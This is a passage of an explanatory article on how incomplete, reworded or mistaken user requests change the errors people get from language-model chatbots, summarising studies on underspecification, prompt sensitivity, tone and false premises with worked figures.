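# How the way people ask and interact affects the errors they get from language models

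## What counts as an error when a person uses a chatbot?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it to follow instructions. A chatbot such as ChatGPT lets a person exchange messages with such a model. The request, or prompt, is everything the person gives the model for a task, including instructions, background, and any examples or attached files.

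The most obvious kind of chatbot error is a false statement, but many failures don't involve one. A reply can be entirely true and still mislead someone because their request left out an important fact or because they misread the reply. The errors people encounter therefore depend on the model, what they ask, how they ask it, and what they do with the reply.

Research on software design helps break such failures into steps. The design theorist Donald Norman divided the use of a machine into seven stages, which include setting a goal, forming an intention, acting on it and judging the result. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) observe in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* that designers mostly took forming the intention for granted. A "Bold" button leaves its user little to decide, but a message box accepts anything, so its user has to work out what the task should be, how to instruct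 the model and what to expect back. Five steps are enough to describe a single request to a chatbot: what the person wants, what they write, how the model interprets it, what it answers, and what the person does with the answer.

### One request, five steps

Suppose Maya is leaving on a trip in ten days and a neighbour has agreed to feed the cat. Maya decides to replace the front-door lock with an electronic one and asks a chatbot for advice.

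Things can go wrong before Maya types anything. She wants the neighbour to be able to get in, and a spare key would do that, so even perfect advice about locks would solve a problem she didn't need to have.

Maya then types "Which smart lock should I buy?" She leaves out that the neighbour has no smartphone, so the lock needs a keypad, and that somebody has to install it within the week. Her request is underspecified, meaning that it omits something needed to tell the wanted answer from other reasonable ones. Subramonyam and colleagues give the example "Write a toast for Taylor", from a person who wants a warm, funny, five-minute speech for a best friend's retirement party. People also leave out information when more is at stake. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios and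 asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide how urgently to seek care. The researchers read 30 of the chatbot conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the relevant information, and in seven of those the person mentioned further symptoms later.

A model can also misinterpret a complete request. Maya might state every requirement, mention in passing that she is flying to Norway, and get a list of locks on sale in Norway. Bean and colleagues observed this in a conversation where the model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the medical problem. Researchers can only infer a model's interpretation from its reply, so distinguishing a misinterpreted request from a badly answered one is partly a matter of judgement.

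Even when the model interprets a request correctly, it may get the facts wrong and recommend a lock that has no keypad. In the medical experiment, two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Maya takes the last step, and she may order the lock without noticing that the reply puts installation two weeks away. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested people on a similar lock problem, one of six everyday decisions in its experiment. Each of 180 participants judged three prepared replies, two of which broke a requirement shown on the screen beside the chat. Participants who got the reply straight away accepted 39% of the faulty ones unchanged, while those who had first answered two questions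 from the assistant about their preferences accepted 52%. The second group felt better understood and spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a reply, against 81 seconds in the first group. Their feeling had some basis, because the replies did follow the preferences they had given, but a reply could follow those preferences and still break the requirement. They also accepted more of the sound replies, 76% against 61%, which suggests that the questions made people more willing to accept a reply of any quality. No participant had to live with the lock afterwards, which may have made them all less careful than a real buyer.

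### When a correct answer still fails

A false answer is wrong whoever reads it, as when a chatbot says a lock has a keypad and it doesn't. An answer can also be correct but address the wrong question. For example, the chatbot might accurately describe an excellent lock that opens by phone when that isn't what Maya needs. Even when an answer is correct and fits her needs, Maya might read "ships in two days" as "installed in two days", or distrust the reply and buy something else.

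False answers may be the hardest errors for users to catch. In a pilot for their experiment, Zheng and colleagues showed 21 people one reply that broke a stated requirement and another that contradicted its own source. Six spotted the broken requirement and one spotted the factual error. The sample is very small, but the difference makes sense because people can check a reply against their own requirements without leaving the page, while checking a fact means opening the source.

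In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) asked people to answer multiple-choice exam questions with a chatbot's help. They examined conversations in which people got a question wrong even though the model alone had answered it correctly 50 times out of 50. Some people submitted a wrong answer although the conversation contained the correct one. More often, the model had given a wrong answer or no clear answer. A main reason was that the person had asked a related but different question, often with critical information missing.

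### Counting errors

A comparison like that needs two measures. Model-alone accuracy is the share of test questions a model gets right when it receives the full question directly. User-with-model accuracy is the share of the same questions that people get right when they can consult the model. (Chang and colleagues call them "AI-alone" and "user-AI" accuracy.)

A model's performance on its own can be very different from the performance of people using it. Bean and colleagues tested three models from 2024, which named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given a whole medical scenario. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The higher figure measures what the models could do when given all the facts, and the lower one measures what people got out of them, so neither should be treated as the models' real accuracy.

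Outside a test there is usually no fixed list of questions, so the more general measure is the observed error rate. This is the share of uses in which the outcome is judged wrong, for given users, tasks, model and method of judging. Changing any of these can change the rate, so different groups of users can get different rates from the same model. Counting complaints misses invisible failures, which the user gives no sign of having noticed. A test's format (its instructions, permitted answers and scoring rules) can also raise or lower the rate on its own.

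### Why people leave things out

People ordinarily leave things out when they talk. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) described conversation as a cooperative effort in which each party expects the other to follow certain maxims. Under the maxims of quantity, speakers should be as informative as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more. Grice compared this to mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects the helper to pass four, rather than two or six. How much a speaker must say depends on what the listener already knows. A friend who knows about Maya's door, budget and neighbour needs only one sentence from her, but a chatbot with none of that background needs a paragraph. If she writes to the chatbot as she would to the friend, she gives it too little information.

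When people talk to each other, misjudging how much to say does little harm, because the listener helps. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this joint work grounding, the process by which two parties try to establish that they have understood each other well enough for their current purposes. A speaker first presents an utterance, and it becomes a contribution to the conversation only when the listener accepts it by giving evidence of understanding. In one of their recorded examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. Alan's question was not a contribution until this exchange had established that Barbara understood it.

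Clark and Brennan also hold that people in conversation try to minimise their combined work, not just the speaker's. Saying a rough sentence and letting the listener help finish it often takes less effort than composing a flawless one. A terse first message to a chatbot, though it looks lazy by the standards of written instructions, is therefore a sensible way to open a conversation, provided the chatbot helps fill in what is missing.

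People can also have trouble telling whether a chatbot has understood them. Clark and Brennan count a fitting reply as excellent evidence that a question was understood, but a chatbot will usually produce a fluent reply on the right topic whether or not the request contained enough information. When Maya reads three tidy paragraphs about smart locks, she gets the usual sign of understanding, even where the model has filled gaps in her request with guesses.

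### Fewer chances to repair a misunderstanding

People often have to clear up problems in conversation. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) examined 48.5 hours of informal talk among families and friends in 12 languages. Listeners signalled a problem about once every 1.4 minutes, by saying "Huh?", asking a more specific question such as "Who?", or offering a guess for the speaker to confirm, such as "she had a boy?". *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that between 3% and 6% of turns in spontaneous two-person dialogue involve a breakdown of this kind.

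Much of this depends on the medium. Face to face, the listener hears each word as the speaker produces it and can frown or interrupt halfway through a sentence. A typed request reaches the model only when it is complete, so the person gets no such reactions while writing. Clark and Brennan argued that when messages do not arrive as the sender produces them, repairs by the other party take much more effort, and senders do better to revise before sending. They had letters and email in mind, decades before chatbots, but the argument applies to chatbots too. Typing does let the writer reread and revise, but this helps only a writer who already suspects that something is missing.

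Otherwise the model has to ask. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared logs of people using ChatGPT and Bing Chat with conversations in which a person played the assistant. The models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns. In 45% they supplied more than the user had reasonably asked for, which runs against Grice's advice to say no more than the purpose requires. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns, compared with 3% when the assistant was human. Problems also tended to continue. In the ChatGPT logs, the chance that a user's turn signalled a problem was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% immediately after a turn that had signalled one.

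A lack of clarifying questions cannot by itself explain why users corrected the models six times as often as they corrected human assistants, because the human assistants also sought clarification in only 2% of their turns. The human conversations came from paid participants working on set tasks, who probably had a clearer idea of what to ask for, and Shaikh and colleagues warn that differences between the datasets make direct comparison difficult. Their chat logs also come from older models, and Zheng and colleagues describe assistants as asking clarifying questions increasingly often.

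### One model, two error rates

An example with invented figures shows how much the requests alone can matter. Suppose a model errs on 5% of complete requests and on 40% of incomplete ones. One group of users writes complete requests 70% of the time and another group 40% of the time. Out of every 100 requests:

| | Complete requests | Errors on complete requests | Errors on incomplete requests | Observed error rate |
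|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 70 | 3.5 | 12 | 15.5% |
| Second group | 40 | 2 | 24 | 26% |

If *c* is the share of complete requests, the observed error rate is 0.05*c* + 0.40(1 − *c*). Every ten-point fall in *c* raises that rate by 3.5 percentage points. This assumes that both groups bring equally hard tasks and use the replies equally well, but real groups may differ in both.

The figures also show why blame is hard to assign. If everyone in the second group wrote complete requests, their error rate would fall from 26% to 5%. It would also fall to 5% if they changed nothing and the model handled incomplete requests as well as complete ones, for example by asking for the missing facts. From these figures alone, the 21 extra errors in every hundred requests could be attributed to either the users or the model.

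## How much does wording alone change the answers?

Maya got a poor answer about smart locks because she left out information the chatbot needed. Suppose she includes that information but types "smrat lock", puts her requirements in a list, or begins with "please". The meaning is the same, so she would expect an equally good answer. Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's correctness when somebody rewords or reformats a request without changing its meaning.

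Early measurements found large effects. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues introduced FormatSpread, a method that changes only the layout of a request, such as its capital letters, spacing and separators, and measures how much the scores vary. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) recounts that Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing changed which models ranked highest. Cao and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023, scored only 9.4% with its worst wording and 45 points higher with its best.

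### Typos, spaces and paraphrases

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether wording still changes the answers of larger and newer models. It covered GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) from the Llama and Qwen families. The questions came from six multiple-choice tests, which cover academic subjects (MMLU), school science (ARC), graduate-level science (GPQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), mathematics (MathQA) and logic (LogiQA). The researchers altered the questions in four ways.

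| Change | Examples | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | typos, extra spaces, missing small words, split or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Padding | five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added text | a persona, an emotional appeal, an explanatory restatement | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | new vocabulary, new sentence structure, free rewording | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

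Each figure is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most damaging change in its row, averaged over the six tests. On the original questions, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.6%, GPT-5 74.0% and Llama 3.1 8B 43.5%.

Romanou and colleagues counted a change as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stayed the same and the question kept all necessary information. They had a model check 2,400 questions with the riskiest word-level changes, and it found five that broke this rule. Splitting a phrase such as "greater than" can alter the logic of a question.

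Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama model in the main comparison, had the largest loss, about 21 points. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the question cut its accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%. The same marks lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by less than 2 points and GPT-5 by less than 1, so the largest loss is a poor guide to how stray punctuation affects stronger models.

Typos hurt the two commercial models more than paraphrasing did. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.3 points to typos and 0.4 to the worst kind of paraphrase. (The 6.5 in the table comes from runs of extra spaces.) GPT-5 lost 9.3 points to typos and 5.7 to paraphrase. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so these figures probably understate how well it copes when it can work through a question first. Its paraphrase loss also varied so much between tests that the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to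 12.4 points.

The contrast between typos and paraphrases depends partly on how severe each change was. Each word had a 50% chance of containing a typo, a far higher rate than most people produce even in a hurry. The paraphrases came from GPT-4o, and a model's rewrite may be tidier than the original and so easier to answer. Still, other evidence suggests that careful paraphrasing has little effect on answers. As a check, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave four models 262 paraphrased questions about priorities, such as whether to deal first with a watercolour or a dog in a raincoat when it starts to rain. It found no reliable shift in their choices, although those questions test preferences rather than correctness.

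A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, but this includes cases where only two nearly equal models swapped places. One swap between neighbours leaves a rank correlation of 0.94 between the old and new rankings, where 1 means identical. When the models saw no worked examples, most alterations gave average correlations between 0.80 and 0.91. Only padding with quotation marks or line breaks reordered the models substantially, with correlations below 0.7.

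Small errors in a prompt can also matter more when the output is code that has to run. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, word-level changes cut the success rate of Qwen 32B from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied broken spellings such as "numbe r" into its code, and the programs failed even when their logic was right.

### Why typos do damage

A language model receives text as tokens, chunks of text that often match whole common words. A typo can break a common word into several unusual fragments, while a paraphrase replaces common words with other common words.

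*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation with typos in 10% of words, a more realistic rate. Without typos, GPT-5.4 averaged 90.8% over four tests of reading, common sense and arithmetic. Its score fell to 81.5% when the typos replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, and to 85.8% when they swapped two adjacent letters. In four open-weight models, fillers such as "um" and "you know" barely changed accuracy, although they made the request longer. When the researchers gave these models the original tokens in place of the damaged ones, accuracy on maths problems recovered fully, so the typos had left the models' ability to reason intact.

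Some of these typos changed the meaning, however. In the maths problems, swapping characters turned a correct answer into a wrong one 77% of the time when a swap involved a number, and 33% of the time otherwise. If 48 becomes 84, the problem is different, and no reader could recover the original. Romanou and colleagues avoided this by leaving equations and mathematical expressions unchanged.

It remains unclear whether reasoning helps. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss under word-level changes only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 lost more points to keyboard typos with reasoning on (14.7) than with it off (9.3). They used only 100 questions per test for GPT-5.4, so the difference could shrink in a larger sample.

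Correcting the text first is also unreliable. Zhu and colleagues found that a spell-checker recovered 30% of the lost accuracy in one condition but reduced accuracy further in two others. When Llama 3.1 8B corrected its own input before a reading test, its score fell from 73% to 13% because it rewrote parts of the passage that the questions depended on.

### How much of the variation comes from wording?

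A fall in average accuracy doesn't show how often individual answers change. If a rewording makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the average stays the same. Romanou and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the variation in a model's results comes from differences between questions and how much comes from different wordings of the same question.

Score each answer *Y* as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For each question, let *p* be the share of wordings that the model answers correctly. Then:

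Variance of *Y* = variance of *p* across questions + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

The variance of *p* measures item difficulty, the extent to which the model reliably gets some questions right and others wrong. The average of *p*(1 − *p*) measures prompt sensitivity. It is zero if rewording a question never changes whether the model gets it right, and highest if the model gets every question right under exactly half of its wordings.

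Take four questions, each in four wordings:

| Question | Correct answers | *p* | *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| D | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the 16 answers are correct, a proportion of 0.5625, so the total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375 = 0.246. The last column averages 0.109, so variation within questions makes up 44% of the total. The remaining 0.137 comes from differences between questions.

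By this measure, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. The commercial models' results also varied less overall, so the same share of variance represents less instability in them. Wording accounted for over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while difficulty was the main source of variance on the other four tests.

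Even these shares are upper bounds, because Romanou and colleagues ran each wording only once. Suppose the model guesses at question B and is right half the time under every wording. Four single runs could easily produce two correct answers and two wrong ones, and the formula would count all that variation as an effect of wording. With many runs, each wording would have a success rate of about 50%, and the apparent effect would disappear. The shares also depend on which changes the researchers chose, since harsher changes would raise them.

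### Wrong answers or unreadable ones?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. A scoring program that looks for an exact phrase can mark a correct answer wrong. On one reading test, a standard word-matching rule gives "Fifty years" only half marks when the reference answer is "50 years". A new instruction that changes how the model phrases its answers can therefore lower its score even when the answers are just as good.

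To test this, the researchers put six sets of questions to seven models through 12 templates, which varied the instructions, the option labels and the requested answer format, but not the questions. They scored the replies in two ways. The older method compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the answer options. With it, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model instead judged whether each reply matched the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to half a point, and the average rank correlation among four open-weight models rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

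Using a model to judge answers adds uncertainty. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines how rewording the judge's instructions affects its verdicts. But Hua and colleagues got very similar results on ARC-Challenge with a second judge, and human raters mostly agreed with the first. Carefully written scoring rules also worked on a mathematics test, where the scoring program could recognise equivalent expressions and scores were about as stable as with the model judge.

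The disagreement with *Brittlebench* is partly about the cause of the instability. Hua and colleagues attribute most of the instability they examined to the scoring, while Romanou and colleagues, in *Brittlebench*, attribute the instability they found to the models. But some of the drops in score in *Brittlebench* also look like scoring failures. The models had to put their answers inside a fixed tag, and the scoring program read only what was inside it. When the prompt included worked examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7% on questions padded with quotation marks. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so many of the model's answers were probably missing or unreadable rather than wrong.

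That explanation fits the typo results less well. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 kept nearly all their accuracy when the researchers padded the questions, which suggests that they had little trouble with the tag, but typos lowered both models' accuracy by several points. Hua and colleagues didn't test typos, so their findings can't resolve this. The two studies largely agree on rephrasing, where their tests are most similar. Among the eight *Brittlebench* models tested without worked examples, only GPT-5 lost more than about one point when questions were paraphrased.

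Average scores can also stay stable while many individual answers change between right and wrong. Hua and colleagues had three people mark the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was marked right. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, the figure was 48%. This matters to a person who asks a question in only one wording, though researchers comparing average scores can often ignore it.

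### Politeness, expert roles and step-by-step instructions

The gap between averages and single questions is clearest in the Prompting Science reports from Wharton's Generative AI Labs. In the first, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each GPQA question 100 times in each wording. Some requests began with "Please answer the following question" and others with "I order you to answer the following question".

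On single questions, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by as much as 60 percentage points between the "please" wording and the order. Neither wording was consistently better, and the differences balanced out over the whole set. With 100 runs per wording, chance alone would rarely produce a gap above 20 points, so the largest differences probably reflect real effects of the wording. These effects are of little practical use because nobody can tell in advance which wording will work better for a particular question. Meincke and colleagues also found that identical requests produced inconsistent answers, so a single run per wording cannot distinguish an effect of the wording from this variation.

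Giving the chatbot a role doesn't reliably help either. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the same lab told six models to act as experts while answering graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. The roles did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it, although guidance from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often encourages the practice. In *Brittlebench*, adding a persona lowered accuracy by 1 point for Claude Opus 4.5, 4 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Llama 3.1 8B. These results concern accuracy on exam questions. A role might still help set the tone or level of an explanation, which neither study measured.

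Unlike politeness, an instruction to "think step by step" asks the model to work differently, and it once made a large difference. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 42% of a set of school maths problems when it answered directly and 90% when it reasoned in steps. Many newer models reason before answering even without the instruction, so they have less to gain from it. In the *Brittlebench* comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 improved only from 92% to 93% on the unaltered questions. The Wharton lab's second report, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, tested eight models and found that the instruction could even worsen the performance of those that already reason.

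### Are rude requests more accurate?

The idea that rudeness helps comes from a small study, *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025), which tested GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions, each written in five tones. The model answered 80.8% correctly when the request was very polite and 84.8% when it was very rude, a gap equal to two of the 50 questions.

It mostly vanished on a second look. Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in a longer *Mind Your Tone*, repeated the test with the same 50 questions and averaged ten runs. GPT-4o now scored 82.2% with very polite requests and 82.6% with very rude ones. They also took 570 questions from MMLU, ten from each of its 57 subjects, and added flattery and threats to the list of tones. These are the average scores over ten runs:

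| Model | Flattering | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5% | 72.6% | 70.9% | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.1% | 80.3% | 82.4% | 78.0% | 71.2% |

Ordinary differences in politeness hardly affected GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two small models were more sensitive, losing 10 to 11 points in the worst cases, but no tone was best for all four. Threats gave Gemini 2.5 Flash its highest score and GPT-5-nano its lowest. Ten runs show that a gap recurs on these 570 questions, but they are weak evidence that it would appear on new ones. The test also used only a handful of phrases for each tone, and one threat, "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you", was harsher than ordinary impatience.

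*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) reports similar results for three other models on six subjects. The models were generally slightly less accurate when requests were very rude than when they were neutral or very polite. The differences were statistically significant only in a few humanities tasks, mainly philosophy and law, and they shrank when the researchers combined the subjects. So being rude or polite to a chatbot is unlikely to make its answers much more accurate.

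### Models from the second half of 2026

The studies discussed so far, even those published in autumn 2026, tested models from before that summer. The best evidence on newer models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. It used 544 simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four closely related versions. Each model attempted every version six times, so the results separate inconsistency between versions from inconsistency between attempts at the same version, which *Brittlebench* could not do.

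The strictest score estimates how often a model would get all four versions right on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of single attempts correctly and reached 92.4% on the strictest score. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 93.4% of single attempts correctly but reached only 73.7% on the strictest score. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest score came from versions that a model failed every time, and the rest came from versions that it got right only some of the time.

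Repeating a request made almost no difference for GPT-6.2 Astra. It got at least one of four attempts at the same version right 97.9% of the time, and all four right 97.5% of the time, so most of its errors came from versions it got wrong on every attempt. When one of the 12 strongest models made any errors in a family, they were usually all in one version, and the model solved the other three on every attempt. Someone who gets a wrong answer from such a model may do better by changing the request than by sending it again.

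However, these families don't isolate wording. A new version might rename objects, reorder clauses or change a picture, and its correct answer could differ from the original's. Some versions were probably harder than others. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version while making few errors on the other three. Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one earlier model had failed. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On tasks without images, the nine strongest models had strict scores between 83% and 97%.

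Some errors also came from a model paying too little attention to wording. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model either solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. This may be a greater danger than a typo for someone whose unusual problem resembles a common one.

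## What happens when a request leaves things out or gets them wrong?

Often the problem is the content of a request, not its spelling or phrasing. Maya's request for a smart lock left out the fact that the neighbour has no smartphone. She might also make a false assumption. The question "Which router do I need for a keypad lock?" assumes that keypad locks need wifi, and many don't. Or she might hint at the answer she hopes for: "I think fingerprint locks are the safest. Which kind do you think is safest?"

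If a request leaves out a fact, the model has to guess it or ask. If the request contains a false assumption, a model that knows the subject can notice and correct it. A hint may well be right, and does harm only when it is wrong and the model follows it.

### Filling a gap with the usual answer

A model that receives an incomplete request and doesn't ask about it has to fill in what's missing, and it tends to assume the most common need. Suppose that 80 of every 100 people who type "Which smart lock should I buy?" want a lock that opens by phone, and the other 20 need a keypad. A model that recommends phone locks to everyone serves 80% of them well, and knowing more about locks wouldn't raise that figure. In general, the error rate can't fall below the share of people who need something other than the most common option, unless the model asks, covers the other needs in its reply or knows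 something else about the user.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often such defaults work. They wrote 60 requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) and left different ones out of the prompts they gave to GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. But on average, models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when the prompt didn't state it.

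Models were best at guessing omitted requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, and reliably guessed 70.7% of them. They were worst at guessing requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather, and reliably guessed 22.9% of those. Maya left out a requirement of this second kind when she didn't mention that the neighbour has no smartphone.

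Defaults can also change without notice. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o between May and August 2024, the model became 48% less likely to produce text that is easy to skim. Someone who had relied on getting skimmable text without asking for it would have gotten worse results from the same request.

### Real questions, made explicit

In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) studied omissions in 653 questions that people had posted with pictures on Korean websites. GPT-5.1 rewrote each question to spell out what it left unsaid, and people checked the rewrites. For example, one person showed a ceiling and asked how to remove "this", and the rewritten version asks how to detach the metal fitting left behind by a white hook. Another model then marked the answers to both versions against a checklist. The researchers also ran a pilot with 100 questions in English.

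| Model | Original question (Korean) | Explicit question (Korean) | Gain (Korean) | Gain (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0% | 57.6% | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5% | 56.7% | 8.1 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 45.2% | 53.0% | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 21.2% | 43.0% | 21.7 | 3.2 |

(Gains are in percentage points and come from unrounded scores.)

Choi and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit most, but in their table only GPT-5 Nano's result supports this, since GPT-5 Mini gained less than the larger GPT-5. In English, Nano gained the least of the four models, although with 100 questions the difference between a gain of 3 points and one of 7 could be due to chance. Nano also scored twice as high on the original questions in English as in Korean. The rewriting may have helped it so much in Korean partly by supplying local knowledge it lacked.

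The gains probably overstate what people could achieve by writing more carefully. GPT-5.1 could look up names on the web, and it described what the picture showed, which is part of answering the question. The researchers had also dropped questions that three older models answered well, so the gains might be smaller for everyday questions.

Web search didn't make up for the omissions. A question like "How do I do this?" contains no useful search terms. GPT-5 scored 55.6% on the original questions with search, still below its 57.6% on the explicit questions without it.

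Making questions explicit also exposed errors that vague wording had hidden. Among answers that lost marks, the share in which the model referred to the wrong part of the picture rose from 5.2% to 16.6%. In 87% of these failures, the model had already failed on the original question, usually with an answer that the researchers had classed as leaving out required facts, so the clearer wording hadn't caused most of them. A general answer about ceiling fixtures doesn't mention a particular screw, so a reader can't tell that the model has picked out the wrong one.

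### A question without its subject

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested what five open-weight models do when they cannot know what the user means. Each model received 142 factual questions, once in full and once with the main subject removed. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the cut questions. When they answered, their error rate was 52.0%, compared with 39.1% on the full questions. These rates cover different sets of questions, because the models answered nearly all the full ones. A fairer comparison uses the 469 cases in which the same model answered both versions of a question. When the subject was removed, the answer went from right to wrong in 97 of these cases and from wrong to right in 20, a net loss of 77 correct answers,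 or about 16% of the cases.

Across all questions, the share of replies with a correct answer fell from 59.9% to 31.8%. The share with a wrong answer also fell slightly, from 38.5% to 34.5%, because so many replies now asked for the missing subject. Whether the omission "caused more errors" therefore depends on whether the count includes those replies.

A reader would have had almost no way to tell the guesses from ordinary answers. Only 5.7% of the answers to cut questions named the subject the model had assumed or mentioned that something was missing. Hedges such as "might" appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to cut questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to full questions, a difference that chance could explain.

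People constantly write "this" and "that", as the Korean questions show, but they usually attach a picture that supplies the meaning. A chatbot gets "this chief" with no picture when a file fails to upload, or when someone believes the chatbot can see their screen. People more often leave out a circumstance than the thing "this" refers to. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, people left out symptoms, and their messages still read as complete.

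That difference affects both main figures. A "this" that refers to nothing shows that something is missing, so models probably ask for clarification less often when the request reads as complete. In the chat logs that Shaikh and colleagues studied, models hardly ever asked. But when someone omits one circumstance, the rest of the request is intact, so the usual answer is more likely to be right. The figures of 33.7% and 52.0% are therefore poor estimates for everyday use. The settings may also have affected them, since Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer "accurately and concisely" and kept the models' reasoning to a minimum.

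Sadi and colleagues cite work by Watson and colleagues, who analysed 369,837 real queries and found more false statements in the replies to underspecified ones. But people may be vaguer about harder subjects, which could also explain the false statements. The paired experiment avoids that problem by using the same question twice.

### Why not state everything?

Writing down every requirement can prevent errors caused by omissions, but models may then meet each requirement less often. Yang and colleagues found that when a prompt stated a single requirement, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B met it 98.7% of the time on average. When a prompt stated 19 together, GPT-4o met each one 85.0% of the time and Llama 79.7%.

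Someone who lists 19 requirements presumably wants all of them met, which will happen less often than the 85% average suggests. If failures were independent, a reply would meet all 19 about 78% of the time at the single-requirement rate (0.987¹⁹), but only about 5% of the time at 85% (0.85¹⁹). Real failures aren't independent, so these figures are rough, but they show how quickly small losses add up over a long list.

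Some of the requirements conflicted. For example, one was for skimmable text, while others were for formatting that made the text harder to skim. The models also failed to follow some requirements that were compatible with the rest. GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples, for instance, fell by 81.3%. Yang and colleagues then had a program search for the best subset of requirements to include in Llama's prompts. The resulting prompts were over 40% shorter, and Llama met 3.8 percentage points more of the requirements on average, because the program could leave out requirements that Llama met by default.

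These were older models working from the kind of standing instructions that software developers write. Maya has perhaps four requirements, and nothing here suggests that she should leave out the keypad. The results suggest that she should mention whatever makes her situation unusual, and that she can usually leave out layout instructions the model would follow anyway.

### Building on a false assumption

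People who supply more detail also have more chances to get something wrong. In *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), three cancer doctors first rated answers to 25 patient questions. They gave GPT-4 Turbo an average of 4.13 out of 5 and the social workers who had originally replied an average of 3.20. But they noticed that the models often answered a question without correcting a mistaken belief in it.

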